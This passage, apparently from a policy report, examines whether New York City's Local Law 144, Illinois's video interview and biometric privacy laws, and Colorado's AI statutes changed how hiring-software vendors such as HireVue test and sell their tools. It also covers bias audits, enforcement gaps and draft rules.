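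The law very probably caused these five audits, since they referred to it. It is less clear whether they count as de facto spread. A vendor that sells to banks in Manhattan has a reason to pay for an audit that those customers need, and it can then show the report to a customer in Texas at no extra cost. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted this for documentation in general. But the Texas customer hasn't tested its own use of the tool, published a result or told its applicants about the software.

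The city lets auditors pool employers' records, which makes it easier for a vendor to arrange one audit for many customers. An employer may rely on the shared audit if it gave the auditor its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Each customer avoids the cost of a separate audit, and small employers with too few records for their own audit can use the shared one.

Gerchick and colleagues found signs that employers were sharing audits in this way. Some reports from different employers contained identical figures, which the researchers call "silent duplicates". They thought reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely included results from the same analyses of tools from HireVue, the video-interview vendor. The reports didn't explain the overlap. Pooled data could account for it, but the researchers couldn't confirm the cause.

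A shared audit can hide what happens at one employer. Suppose a small company uses a tool that selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.6. A much larger company uses the same tool and selects 4,500 of 9,000 men and 4,500 of 9,000 women, a ratio of 1. Together they selected 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.96. Both companies can post that figure, even though it doesn't show the disparity at the small one.

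Pooling can also bring records from other parts of the country into a New York audit. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) inferred from the racial mix in some published audits that the applicants might not be from New York. Both work for Eticas, which sells auditing software, but their claim is plausible because it fits the rules and a larger sample gives an auditor more statistical power.

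If they are right, the law has had a narrow effect outside the city by leading auditors to examine how some tools treat applicants in other states. An employer in Ohio might supply records to the pool because its vendor asked, without knowing that a New York law prompted the request. Its applicants would still get no notice, and it could keep using the tool without an audit of its own. A pooled audit is therefore good evidence that the vendor tested a product it sells nationally, but not that employers elsewhere accepted the city's rule.

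Auditors also had trouble getting the data. One told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among clients' biggest obstacles, and that the audit team had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what it needed. Others ran into nondisclosure agreements between vendors and their customers. The law put pressure on these vendors even though it gave them no duties. The interviews don't show whether vendors then changed their standard contracts for customers in other states.

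The 16 people interviewed were mostly positive about the law's aims and critical of its design. Several said it had helped them sell broader services, such as advice on managing data or preparing for the EU's AI Act. One said audits had prompted clients to think about responsible AI across the company. The law could indirectly influence practices outside the city in this way, since a company that improves its records for a New York audit may keep better records everywhere. But these accounts come from people who sell the services, and the researchers didn't check them against what clients did.

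### Did the audits make tools less biased?

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the reports they collected, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The percentages differ partly because the second is a share of audits rather than of ratios. An audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, one for each sex, race and combination of the two, so a few low ratios spread across many audits can produce a high share of audits with at least one low ratio.

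Neither figure describes hiring tools in general, because employers choose whether to publish. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that removed its audit from its website before their study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have hidden a bad result or stopped using the tool in the city, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

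Missing data adds more doubt. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, some applicants had not given their sex or race. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest possible selection rate for each group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true rate could lie anywhere between

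s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. In the earlier example, the tool selected 120 of 400 women. With another 100 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be as low as 120/500, or 24%, and as high as 220/500, or 44%. If the men's rate stays at 40%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anything from 0.6 to 1.1.

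When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed enough information, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the method's assumptions are extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even so, a published ratio of 0.9 isn't firm evidence that a tool treats groups alike.

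About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores randomly. An audit of random scores can't show how the tool treats people. Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that some of their peers inferred race or sex from applicants' names, which the rules forbid. One described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women.

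To find out whether the law improved the tools, researchers would need to compare the same tool over time. Gerchick and colleagues tried this with 25 reports from 2023 and found a 2024 successor for 13 of them. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, missed the yearly deadline or posted the new report somewhere else. Even the 13 pairs often lacked a version number or other sign of whether the vendor had changed the product. A ratio that rose from 0.78 to 0.85 could reflect a better model, a different group of applicants or a different choice of data.

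No study has measured the same tools inside and outside the city. An auditor described clients who first denied that their tool could be biased, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Some of them may have asked the vendor for a fix, and a vendor that fixed a shared model would have fixed it for customers everywhere. This is the most plausible way Local Law 144 could have changed tools nationally, but the research on the law so far contains no documented case. A later section examines what individual vendors have said about their products.

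### Enforcement from 2023 to 2025

Employers had little reason to fear enforcement in the law's first two years. DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

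The comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general help line, to report problems with hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

DCWP had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 cases and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. The review did not cover companies that had posted nothing.

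Sources disagree about whether the law lets DCWP investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that it doesn't, while the comptroller's office concluded that it does but that DCWP rarely used the power. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. Timko and Schmidt, summarizing the comptroller's findings, described such actions as rare.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the city's technology office on difficult audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting,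 which sells audits under the law and so has an interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement. But they also reported what the city refused to do, which suggests that they weren't exaggerating its promises.

This weak enforcement may explain the small number of audits up to 2025 as much as the law's design does, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### The city agency in 2026

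DCWP has changed since then. Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, who led the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau during the Biden administration, as commissioner. By April the agency had adopted an "aggressive enforcement posture", according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), written in November, reports that the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. The agency also has a new research and analytics division, which should help with data-heavy investigations.

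WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making, a category that includes hiring software, among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. In the fall, Levine set out the administration's AI strategy, which emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is one of the few existing city laws that deal with AI directly.

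The cases the city has publicized this year suggest other priorities, however. In February DCWP sent employment agencies warning letters about illegal fees charged to job seekers. Later the city announced settlements with Walgreens and three other companies, which agreed to pay $2.1 million to more than 1,600 workers and $218,000 in penalties and costs. Those cases arose under the city's laws on work schedules and time off, according to NYC CLC's *Mamdani Administration Recovers $2.3 Million for Workers in Major Labor Rights Crackdown*. Neither action involved hiring software, and it is not yet clear whether the tougher approach has led to a penalty under Local Law 144.

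The rules appear not to have changed. In July 2026, the city's official page for them, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the version that took effect on July 5, 2023. The City Council passed a related measure, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), in December 2025, and it became law in January 2026 without the mayor's signature. It orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but it adds no duties for private employers and does not change the "substantially assist" condition.

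Stricter enforcement would make ignoring the law riskier, but it wouldn't necessarily spread the law's effects beyond the city. An employer that fears a fine could commission an audit, give the score less weight in its New York hiring, or switch the tool off there, as one company has already done. Vendors would probably get more audit requests from their New York customers, and some would find it cheaper to arrange a shared audit than to answer each request separately. More employers in other states would then have access to a bias audit of their tool, though they might not read it.

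## Did Illinois's video interview law change what vendors sell?

New York City's audits show that someone tested a tool, but not whether the vendor changed it. In March 2020, less than three months after Illinois's video interview law took effect, the vendor HireVue stopped building facial analysis into its new assessments, including those for jobs outside Illinois. The timing suggests a link to the law, but HireVue gave other reasons, and dropping the feature didn't free its customers from any of the law's duties.

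### What employers have to do

The *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (Illinois Compiled Statutes, 2023) applies to employers that use AI to analyze recorded video interviews for jobs based in Illinois. Before the interview, they must notify applicants, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get their consent.

The employer may not use AI to evaluate anyone who refuses. The act doesn't say what should happen to that person's application. A recruiter could watch the video instead, but the act doesn't require the employer to offer this.

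Employers may share the videos only with people whose expertise or technology they need to evaluate the applicant. If an applicant asks for deletion, the employer has 30 days to delete the video and tell everyone who received a copy to delete theirs, including backups. Those recipients must comply, so a vendor that stores the videos has one duty of its own and needs software that can find and erase one person's recording. A vendor could offer that function to customers everywhere at little extra cost, but a vendor with European customers probably needed it already to comply with the GDPR's right to deletion.

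Employers can easily confine the duties to Illinois. A retailer hiring in Chicago and Indianapolis can show the consent form only to people applying for the Chicago jobs. The act also sets no penalty and gives applicants no express right to sue, so an employer that skips the form in Chicago takes little obvious risk under this law.

Kammerer (2023), in an *Iowa Law Review* note on video interviews, argued that to protect applicants properly, state laws need informed consent, data privacy rights and a system of accountability for biased algorithms. The original Illinois act had a version of the first two but nothing on bias, an omission the legislature tried to correct in 2021.

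### Three years without a report

Illinois's *Public Act 102-0047* added a reporting duty, from January 1, 2022, for any employer that "relies solely" on AI analysis of a video interview to decide who gets an in-person interview. The employer must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it invited, those it didn't invite and those it hired. Each report covers the 12 months to November 30 and is due by the end of December. The state's commerce department then has until July 1 to tell the governor and legislature whether the data show racial bias.

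In June 2023 the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (2023) told legislators that no employer had reported data for the year ending in November 2022, which left the department nothing to analyze. Its June 2024 letter gave the same result for the following year, as did its *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the year after that. The catalogue entry for the *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026), issued that June, describes the duty but doesn't give the number of filings, so only three consecutive years without filings are confirmed.

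Illinois employers do file paperwork under other laws. The state approved 3,175 submissions for equal pay certificates in fiscal year 2024, according to the Commission on Government Forecasting and Accountability's *Abstracts of State Reports* (2025). But every large employer needs one of those certificates, and a company can't easily dispute its size, whereas the video reporting duty depends on the word "solely", which the act doesn't define.

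The most innocent explanation is that a person takes part in every decision. According to HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025), the employer always makes the final decision. The company's chief executive said in 2021 that the software generally sorts candidates into tiers by their likelihood of success. If it sorts 1,000 candidates and a recruiter glances at the top tier and invites everyone in it, the AI has done nearly all the selecting, but the employer can say that a recruiter made the choice. New York City's law would probably cover this employer because the score outweighs every other criterion, but Illinois's reporting duty might not.

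Some employers may have added a quick human check to avoid the reporting duty, which would mean the law changed how they hire. Others may have replaced the in-person interview with a live video call, which arguably also takes them outside the law's wording. Some may not know about the duty, or may ignore it because the act sets no penalty.

There are also few possible filers. Only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its predictive scoring in early 2021, and the rest had people review the videos, as Kahn (2021) reported in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*.

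The zeros don't show how common each explanation is. Human involvement probably accounts for much of the silence, because vendors sell these tools as aids to a recruiter. The Illinois law is much less likely to be the reason they do so. HireVue's statement links the employer's final say to the company's position under EU and UK law.

Illinois's reporting duty has produced no data on racial bias, and it has given vendors little reason to add a reporting function for Illinois, let alone for the rest of the country.

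### Why HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue's software used to score candidates partly on facial movements, such as smiling or furrowing the brow. On November 6, 2019, eight weeks before Illinois's law took effect, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Federal Trade Commission to act against HireVue. EPIC accused it of unfair and deceptive practices, in part because the company denied using facial recognition while it analyzed facial expressions (EPIC's *In re HireVue*).

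HireVue discontinued its facial analysis feature in March 2020, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, published by SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff. The company made its main public announcement in a press release on January 12, 2021, saying it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020 (HireVue, 2021). It didn't say when customers with older assessments lost the feature.

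HireVue published an outside audit at the same time, but the audit was done too late to have prompted the removal. ORCAA (2021), the auditing firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, did its work in April and May 2020, after the removal. HireVue had commissioned the audit more than a year before New York City passed its audit law, so vendors sometimes test for bias when no law requires it.

HireVue's main explanation for dropping facial analysis was technical. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, wrote in *Industry leadership* (2021) that software had become much better at analyzing language, and that the company's research found visual data no longer added much. She hoped that dropping it would become an industry standard. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, acknowledged to Wired that public outcry also played a part in the decision, and said the feature added some value but "wasn't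 worth the concern" (*Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, Wired, 2021).

Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These figures seem hard to reconcile with EPIC's complaint, which cited HireVue as saying that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

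Both could be true, because an input can carry weight in a score without adding much information. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. As a hypothetical example, suppose a score for a candidate's words correlates at 0.40 with later job performance, a score for the face correlates at 0.30, and the two scores correlate at 0.70 with each other. The best linear model then puts about a tenth of its weight on the face score. If a company refitted the model without that score, the share of variation in performance that the model explains would fall only from 16.1% to 16.0%.

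The figures come from HireVue, which had an interest in showing it had given up little. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Wired he was surprised, because facial analysis had been a "keystone feature" of the product HireVue marketed. Facial analysis may have helped sell the software even if it barely improved the predictions.

EPIC connected the withdrawal to its own complaint in a statement headlined "HireVue, Facing FTC Complaint From EPIC, Halts Use of Facial Recognition" (EPIC, 2021). The complaint fits the change quite well, since it included an accusation specifically about faces. But EPIC had also objected to the analysis of candidates' intonation, and HireVue kept analyzing speech.

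The case that Illinois's law changed what vendors sell rests mostly on timing, but the law could plausibly have had that effect. It made employers explain to applicants what characteristics the AI used, and some employers may not have wanted to tell people that software would score their faces. They could have asked HireVue for a version without face scoring.

Two facts count against the idea that the law led HireVue to drop facial analysis. An employer that analyzes only a candidate's words still has to give notice, explain the AI and get consent, so dropping facial analysis saved employers none of the law's steps. HireVue could also have limited the change to Illinois more easily than most vendors, because, as Parker told SHRM, it had thousands of customized models, each built for a particular role at a particular employer. Some of those roles existed in many states, but many of the models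 would have had nothing to do with Illinois.

HireVue didn't credit the law in its January 2021 statements either. The press release and Zuloaga's post both mention the law, but only to say that the company supported it. HireVue had no obvious reason to hide the law's influence, since it was already praising the law in public and admitting that criticism had influenced the company. Silence about a law isn't always informative, because a company may prefer to present a change made for legal reasons as leadership.

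The best-supported explanation is Parker's, that HireVue dropped facial analysis because it had little technical value and had become an embarrassment. EPIC's complaint was part of the criticism of the feature, and the Illinois law may have added to it. Showing that the law caused the change would require evidence from inside the company, such as an email or a customer's request that cites the law. By the test in the first section, this was a nationwide product change with a better explanation than the law.

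### The law that lets applicants sue

An older Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, puts more direct pressure on vendors. It covers identifiers such as face geometry and voiceprints. A vendor or employer that collects them must get written consent and publish a policy on how long it keeps them.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one, according to *The US AI Regulatory Landscape*, a guide from the company Glacis. A vendor that negligently scanned the faces of 20,000 Illinois applicants without proper consent could owe $20 million, even at one violation each. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation. HireVue therefore had reason to worry about this law for more than a year before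 it dropped facial analysis.

Kristen Deyerler sued HireVue on January 27, 2022, a year after the company's announcement, so the suit can't have caused the withdrawal. The complaint in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2022) accused HireVue of collecting applicants' biometric data in video interviews without informed written consent. HireVue answered that nine of the ten interviews at issue had collected no visual data, as Bloomberg Law reported in *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022).

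HireVue also argued in its defense that the newer video interview law displaced the biometric law for AI interviews because it dealt with them specifically. Judge Jeremy Daniel of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected this argument in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* in February 2024. He found no sign that legislators had meant to limit the right to sue under the biometric law, and held that companies may have duties under both laws.

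If HireVue had won that argument, a law with no stated penalty would have replaced one with fixed damages. HireVue may therefore have supported the video law for a simpler reason than the one Vogel described. The law required little of vendors and gave them a possible defense against one that required more.

The judge also held that HireVue had to answer the claims in Illinois, although it is based in Utah and said it had no meaningful corporate presence in the state. HireVue had knowingly sold its software to a Chicago insurer, which used it to interview one of the plaintiffs. A vendor therefore can't avoid the biometric law just by keeping its offices elsewhere.

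The ruling let most of the claims proceed, but it didn't establish that HireVue had scanned anyone's face, because a judge at that stage has to accept the complaint's allegations as true. HireVue's evidence was that most customers didn't buy its AI assessments and that only one of the six plaintiffs had taken one.

Judge Daniel also postponed deciding whether enough of the conduct had happened in Illinois. The state's laws generally apply only to events that occur "primarily and substantially" there, so an applicant who records an interview in Texas for a Texas job would have a hard time suing under the biometric law.

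The judge refused to dismiss a revised complaint in late 2025. Two months later, on January 20, 2026, the three applicants then pursuing the case dropped it in a joint filing with HireVue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). Such a filing can follow a private settlement or the plaintiffs giving up. The case ended without a finding that HireVue had broken the law.

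In theory, the biometric law gives a vendor a much stronger reason to change its product than the video law does. The vendor itself may have to pay, the amount grows with the number of applicants, and it can avoid most of the risk by not measuring faces. After the 2024 ruling, the law firm Epstein Becker Green advised employers to vet their vendors and told vendors to learn which state laws apply to them (*Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*).

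HireVue's conduct doesn't confirm that lawsuits had this effect. Its January 2021 statements mention neither the biometric law nor the risk of a suit. It continued to analyze speech, although the biometric law covers voiceprints. A transcript of someone's answers isn't a voiceprint, so speech may have carried less risk than faces, but the company still kept some data that might lead to a claim. It could also have complied more cheaply by getting written consent from applicants in Illinois and leaving the product unchanged. Fear of lawsuits remains a plausible reason for the withdrawal, and perhaps a better one than the video law, but the direct evidence for it is no stronger.

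### The 2026 ban on discriminatory effects

Illinois has since adopted a rule that covers much more than video. HB 3773, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It didn't replace the video law, which *Current Regulations on AI in Employment Decisions* (University of Cincinnati Law Review, 2026) still listed among the rules for employers in March.

The amendment defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or content (Gage, Evans and colleagues, *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*, 2026). This includes generative AI, so the amendment may cover an employer that asks a chatbot to compare résumés as well as one that buys a ranking tool. The rule applies to promotion, discipline and firing as well as hiring.

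The ban on discriminatory effects applies even if the employer didn't intend them. The amendment also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. A model without any data on race could still favor white applicants if it learned that people from certain mostly white zip codes stay longer in their jobs.

The amendment's limit on zip codes could affect a product that a vendor sells nationally. Removing zip codes from a shared model may take little work, and a vendor might prefer that to maintaining a separate model for Illinois. But the amendment forbids zip codes only when they are used as a proxy for protected classes, so a vendor could argue for keeping them to estimate commutes. A vendor that already removed them because of federal discrimination law would not need to change its model.

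Illinois's proposed notice rules of May 15, 2026 would have required employers to tell workers how they use AI and what kinds of data go into decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*, by the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, explains that draft rules would also have covered employers' agents, including recruiters and other third parties. That could have applied the rules directly to some vendors.

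The Illinois Department of Human Rights had invited comments until June 29 and scheduled a hearing for June 10 (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026), but it canceled the hearing when it withdrew the draft. It said it needed to keep working with other state agencies, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). In late August, the Washington Legal Foundation still described the rulemaking as postponed.

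The law firm Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that employers must still give notice, even though the form of that notice is unclear. A cautious employer could base a detailed notice on the withdrawn draft, while another might add a single sentence to its Illinois job postings. Vendors have little reason to build a standard notice into their products until the department decides what the notice must contain.

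## What did Colorado's AI Act change before it was replaced?

New York City and Illinois placed nearly all of their duties on employers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would also have required vendors to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the tools they sold. On paper it was the state rule most likely to change how vendors build hiring software, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law that drops most of the duties on testing and prevention. The 2024 act could have changed products only if firms prepared for it early, and it is uncertain how many did. National business groups did respond, pressing for changes to the act and later to the rules for its replacement.

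### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in one. These included decisions about hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. A ranking model would usually have met that test even if a recruiter made the final choice. An employer can avoid New York City's law by giving the score a little less weight, but that alone would not have exempted it from Colorado's.

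The Act required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavor people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The duty covered risks a firm should have foreseen as well as those it knew about. It didn't require a particular design, so a vendor might have met it by testing a model, fixing it or warning customers against certain uses.

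The documentation rules were more specific. A vendor had to explain to customers in writing how it had evaluated the tool for discrimination before offering it, how it had checked the training data for bias, and what it had done to reduce the risks. A vendor that had never tested its model would have struggled to provide this. Vendors also had to describe on their websites the high-risk systems they sold and how they managed the risks.

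The act required employers to have a risk management program and to complete an impact assessment of each system. They had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial modification. Employers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from both requirements if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

The act also had a reporting rule that could have had effects in other states. If a Denver hospital had found that its model for ranking applicants unlawfully disadvantaged older people, it would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general. If the hospital had also sent the vendor a credible report, the vendor would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general and every customer it knew was using the system. The act counted only customers doing business in Colorado, but those would have included many national retailers and banks. A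 retailer that also used the model in Ohio would have learned of a possible fault there, and the vendor would have had a strong reason to fix the model for all its customers.

Colorado's AI Act would have judged an employer's program for managing AI risks partly against one of two outside standards or an equivalent framework. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on identifying and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI, and companies can hire outside auditors to certify that they meet it. A firm that found and fixed its own violation could also have used compliance with recognized frameworks as a defense. Both standards concern a company's internal processes, so a firm that adopted one for Colorado would probably have applied it well beyond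 the state.

### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, but expressed "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, Consumer Reports had welcomed the bill for giving people explanations and appeals, but warned that the state would need to enforce it aggressively.

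Business groups objected mainly to the risk management programs and impact assessments, according to *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM. By December 2024 the software industry group BSA had prepared a marked-up copy of the act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which the legislature posted on its website.

Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the act in the regular 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, partly to reconsider it. The legislature still couldn't agree on the act's substance, so it moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

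The governor's AI policy working group drafted a replacement for the act. Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, describes the draft as a shift from prescribed internal programs to disclosure. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the original act, and Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer.

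The replacement bill, SB 26-189, reached the Senate on May 1 and passed on May 12, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Polis signed it two days later. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the lead sponsor of the 2024 act, also led this bill. It had 45 sponsors from both parties, up from nine for the 2024 act, all Democrats.

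Supporters presented the new law as a compromise. Senate President James Coleman called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. EPIC objected that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements. No firm ever had to complete an assessment under the old duties, so neither side could point to experience with them. Businesses may have exaggerated the cost and advocates what the assessments would have found.

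### What replaced it

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205), never in force | 2026 law (SB 26-189), from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI that makes an important decision or is a substantial factor in it | ADMT that materially influences an important decision |
| People covered in hiring | Colorado residents | Applicants who live in Colorado and people seeking jobs there |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by vendors and employers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
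| Vendor documentation | Uses, limits, training data, bias testing and steps to reduce risk | Uses, limits, training data categories and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Employer's internal duties | Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Records kept for three years |
| Before the decision | Notice and a description of the system | Notice, which may be a public posting |
| After a rejection | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
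| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone, usually after 60 days to fix the violation, until 2030 |

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a tool "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. If software ranks 300 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 40 résumés, the law applies because the ranking determined whom the recruiter considered. If the recruiter uses a chatbot only to summarize all 300 résumés, the law doesn't apply. If the chatbot also labels some applicants "strong match", the law probably does apply, because the label is a recommendation.

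Whether the law applies depends on where the applicant lives and where the job is. It covers someone in Texas who applies for a job in Denver. Read literally, it also covers a Denver resident who applies for a job in Chicago, if the employer does business in Colorado. An employer that wanted to limit its notices would have to check both locations. Since a public posting meets the notice requirement, many employers may put one notice on a national careers page. Applicants the law doesn't cover would also see it, but they wouldn't gain the right to an explanation or a review.

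After rejecting an applicant, an employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also tell the applicant how to find out which tool it used and what kinds of personal data went into the tool. Applicants can have factual errors corrected, such as a wrong employment date, but can't demand a different score. If they request human review, the reviewer must have training and authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the tool's output. An employer can refuse a review that isn't "commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define.

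Vendors no longer have to provide an account of their bias testing, which is the biggest loss from the 2024 act's vendor requirements. They must now disclose "known" limitations and risks, so a vendor that never tests its model may have less to disclose than one that does. The 2024 act discouraged vendors from skipping tests by covering foreseeable risks too.

Colorado's 2026 law states that both vendors and employers may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, with fault divided in proportion to each one's share. A vendor is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. This gives vendors a reason to test the uses they promote, but also to describe those uses narrowly. For example, a vendor might say its ranking tool is meant to order applications for reading, not to reject anyone, even if it knows that recruiters rarely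 read past the first page. A court might still look at how the vendor had marketed or configured the tool.

The state has planned for little extra enforcement. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would require another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general must report on enforcement actions and cure periods every January from 2028, but that requirement expires along with the cure period at the start of 2030, so only two reports are certain.

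### The draft rules and the objections

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and applicants' rights by January 1, 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out on August 11 and covered far more than the wording of notices.

In one example from Colorado's draft, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. New York City's law would probably not cover that employer. Under Colorado's draft, the employer would have to tell a rejected candidate how it had used the score. If the score was a main reason for the rejection, the employer would also have to disclose the score itself and the personal data behind it.

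This could require changes to the software, because an employer can explain a score only if the tool can retrieve it months later and show what produced it. The draft therefore called for vendors to give customers instructions, where appropriate, for working out the main factors behind an output. A vendor whose model produces only a number might have to add an explanation feature. Leaving it on for customers in other states would then cost little, although some of those customers may not want a record that a rejected applicant's lawyer could request.

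The draft also covered tools that combine several companies' software. A company that builds a hiring application on another firm's language model would have to obtain that firm's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on to its customers. The language model company might then write a document for a customer it has never dealt with directly.

Employers and vendors commented more on when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The August draft offered two possible standards and a presumption that employers could rebut, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded that the presumption would apply to most applicant screening, résumé-ranking and interview-scoring products. Hiring from the top of a ranked list would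 trigger it.

The department had planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but issued it on October 6, 20 days before the public hearing. Under this draft, the state would presume that the output materially influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer had independently considered substantial information.

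The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, asked the department to drop the consistency test. The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that the test confuses correlation with causation. A trained recruiter and an accurate tool will often favor the same applicant for independent reasons, so the presumption would apply more often to accurate tools.

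The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the evidence that would show whether the ranking influenced the decision, such as how long the recruiter spent on each file and how often recruiters overruled the ranking, is held by the employer and not the rejected applicant. Without a presumption, an employer could say that a person made the decision, and the applicant couldn't check. Illinois's reporting duty may have produced no data for much the same reason. The presumption will apply to some employers that ignored the score, but they can rebut it if they keep records.

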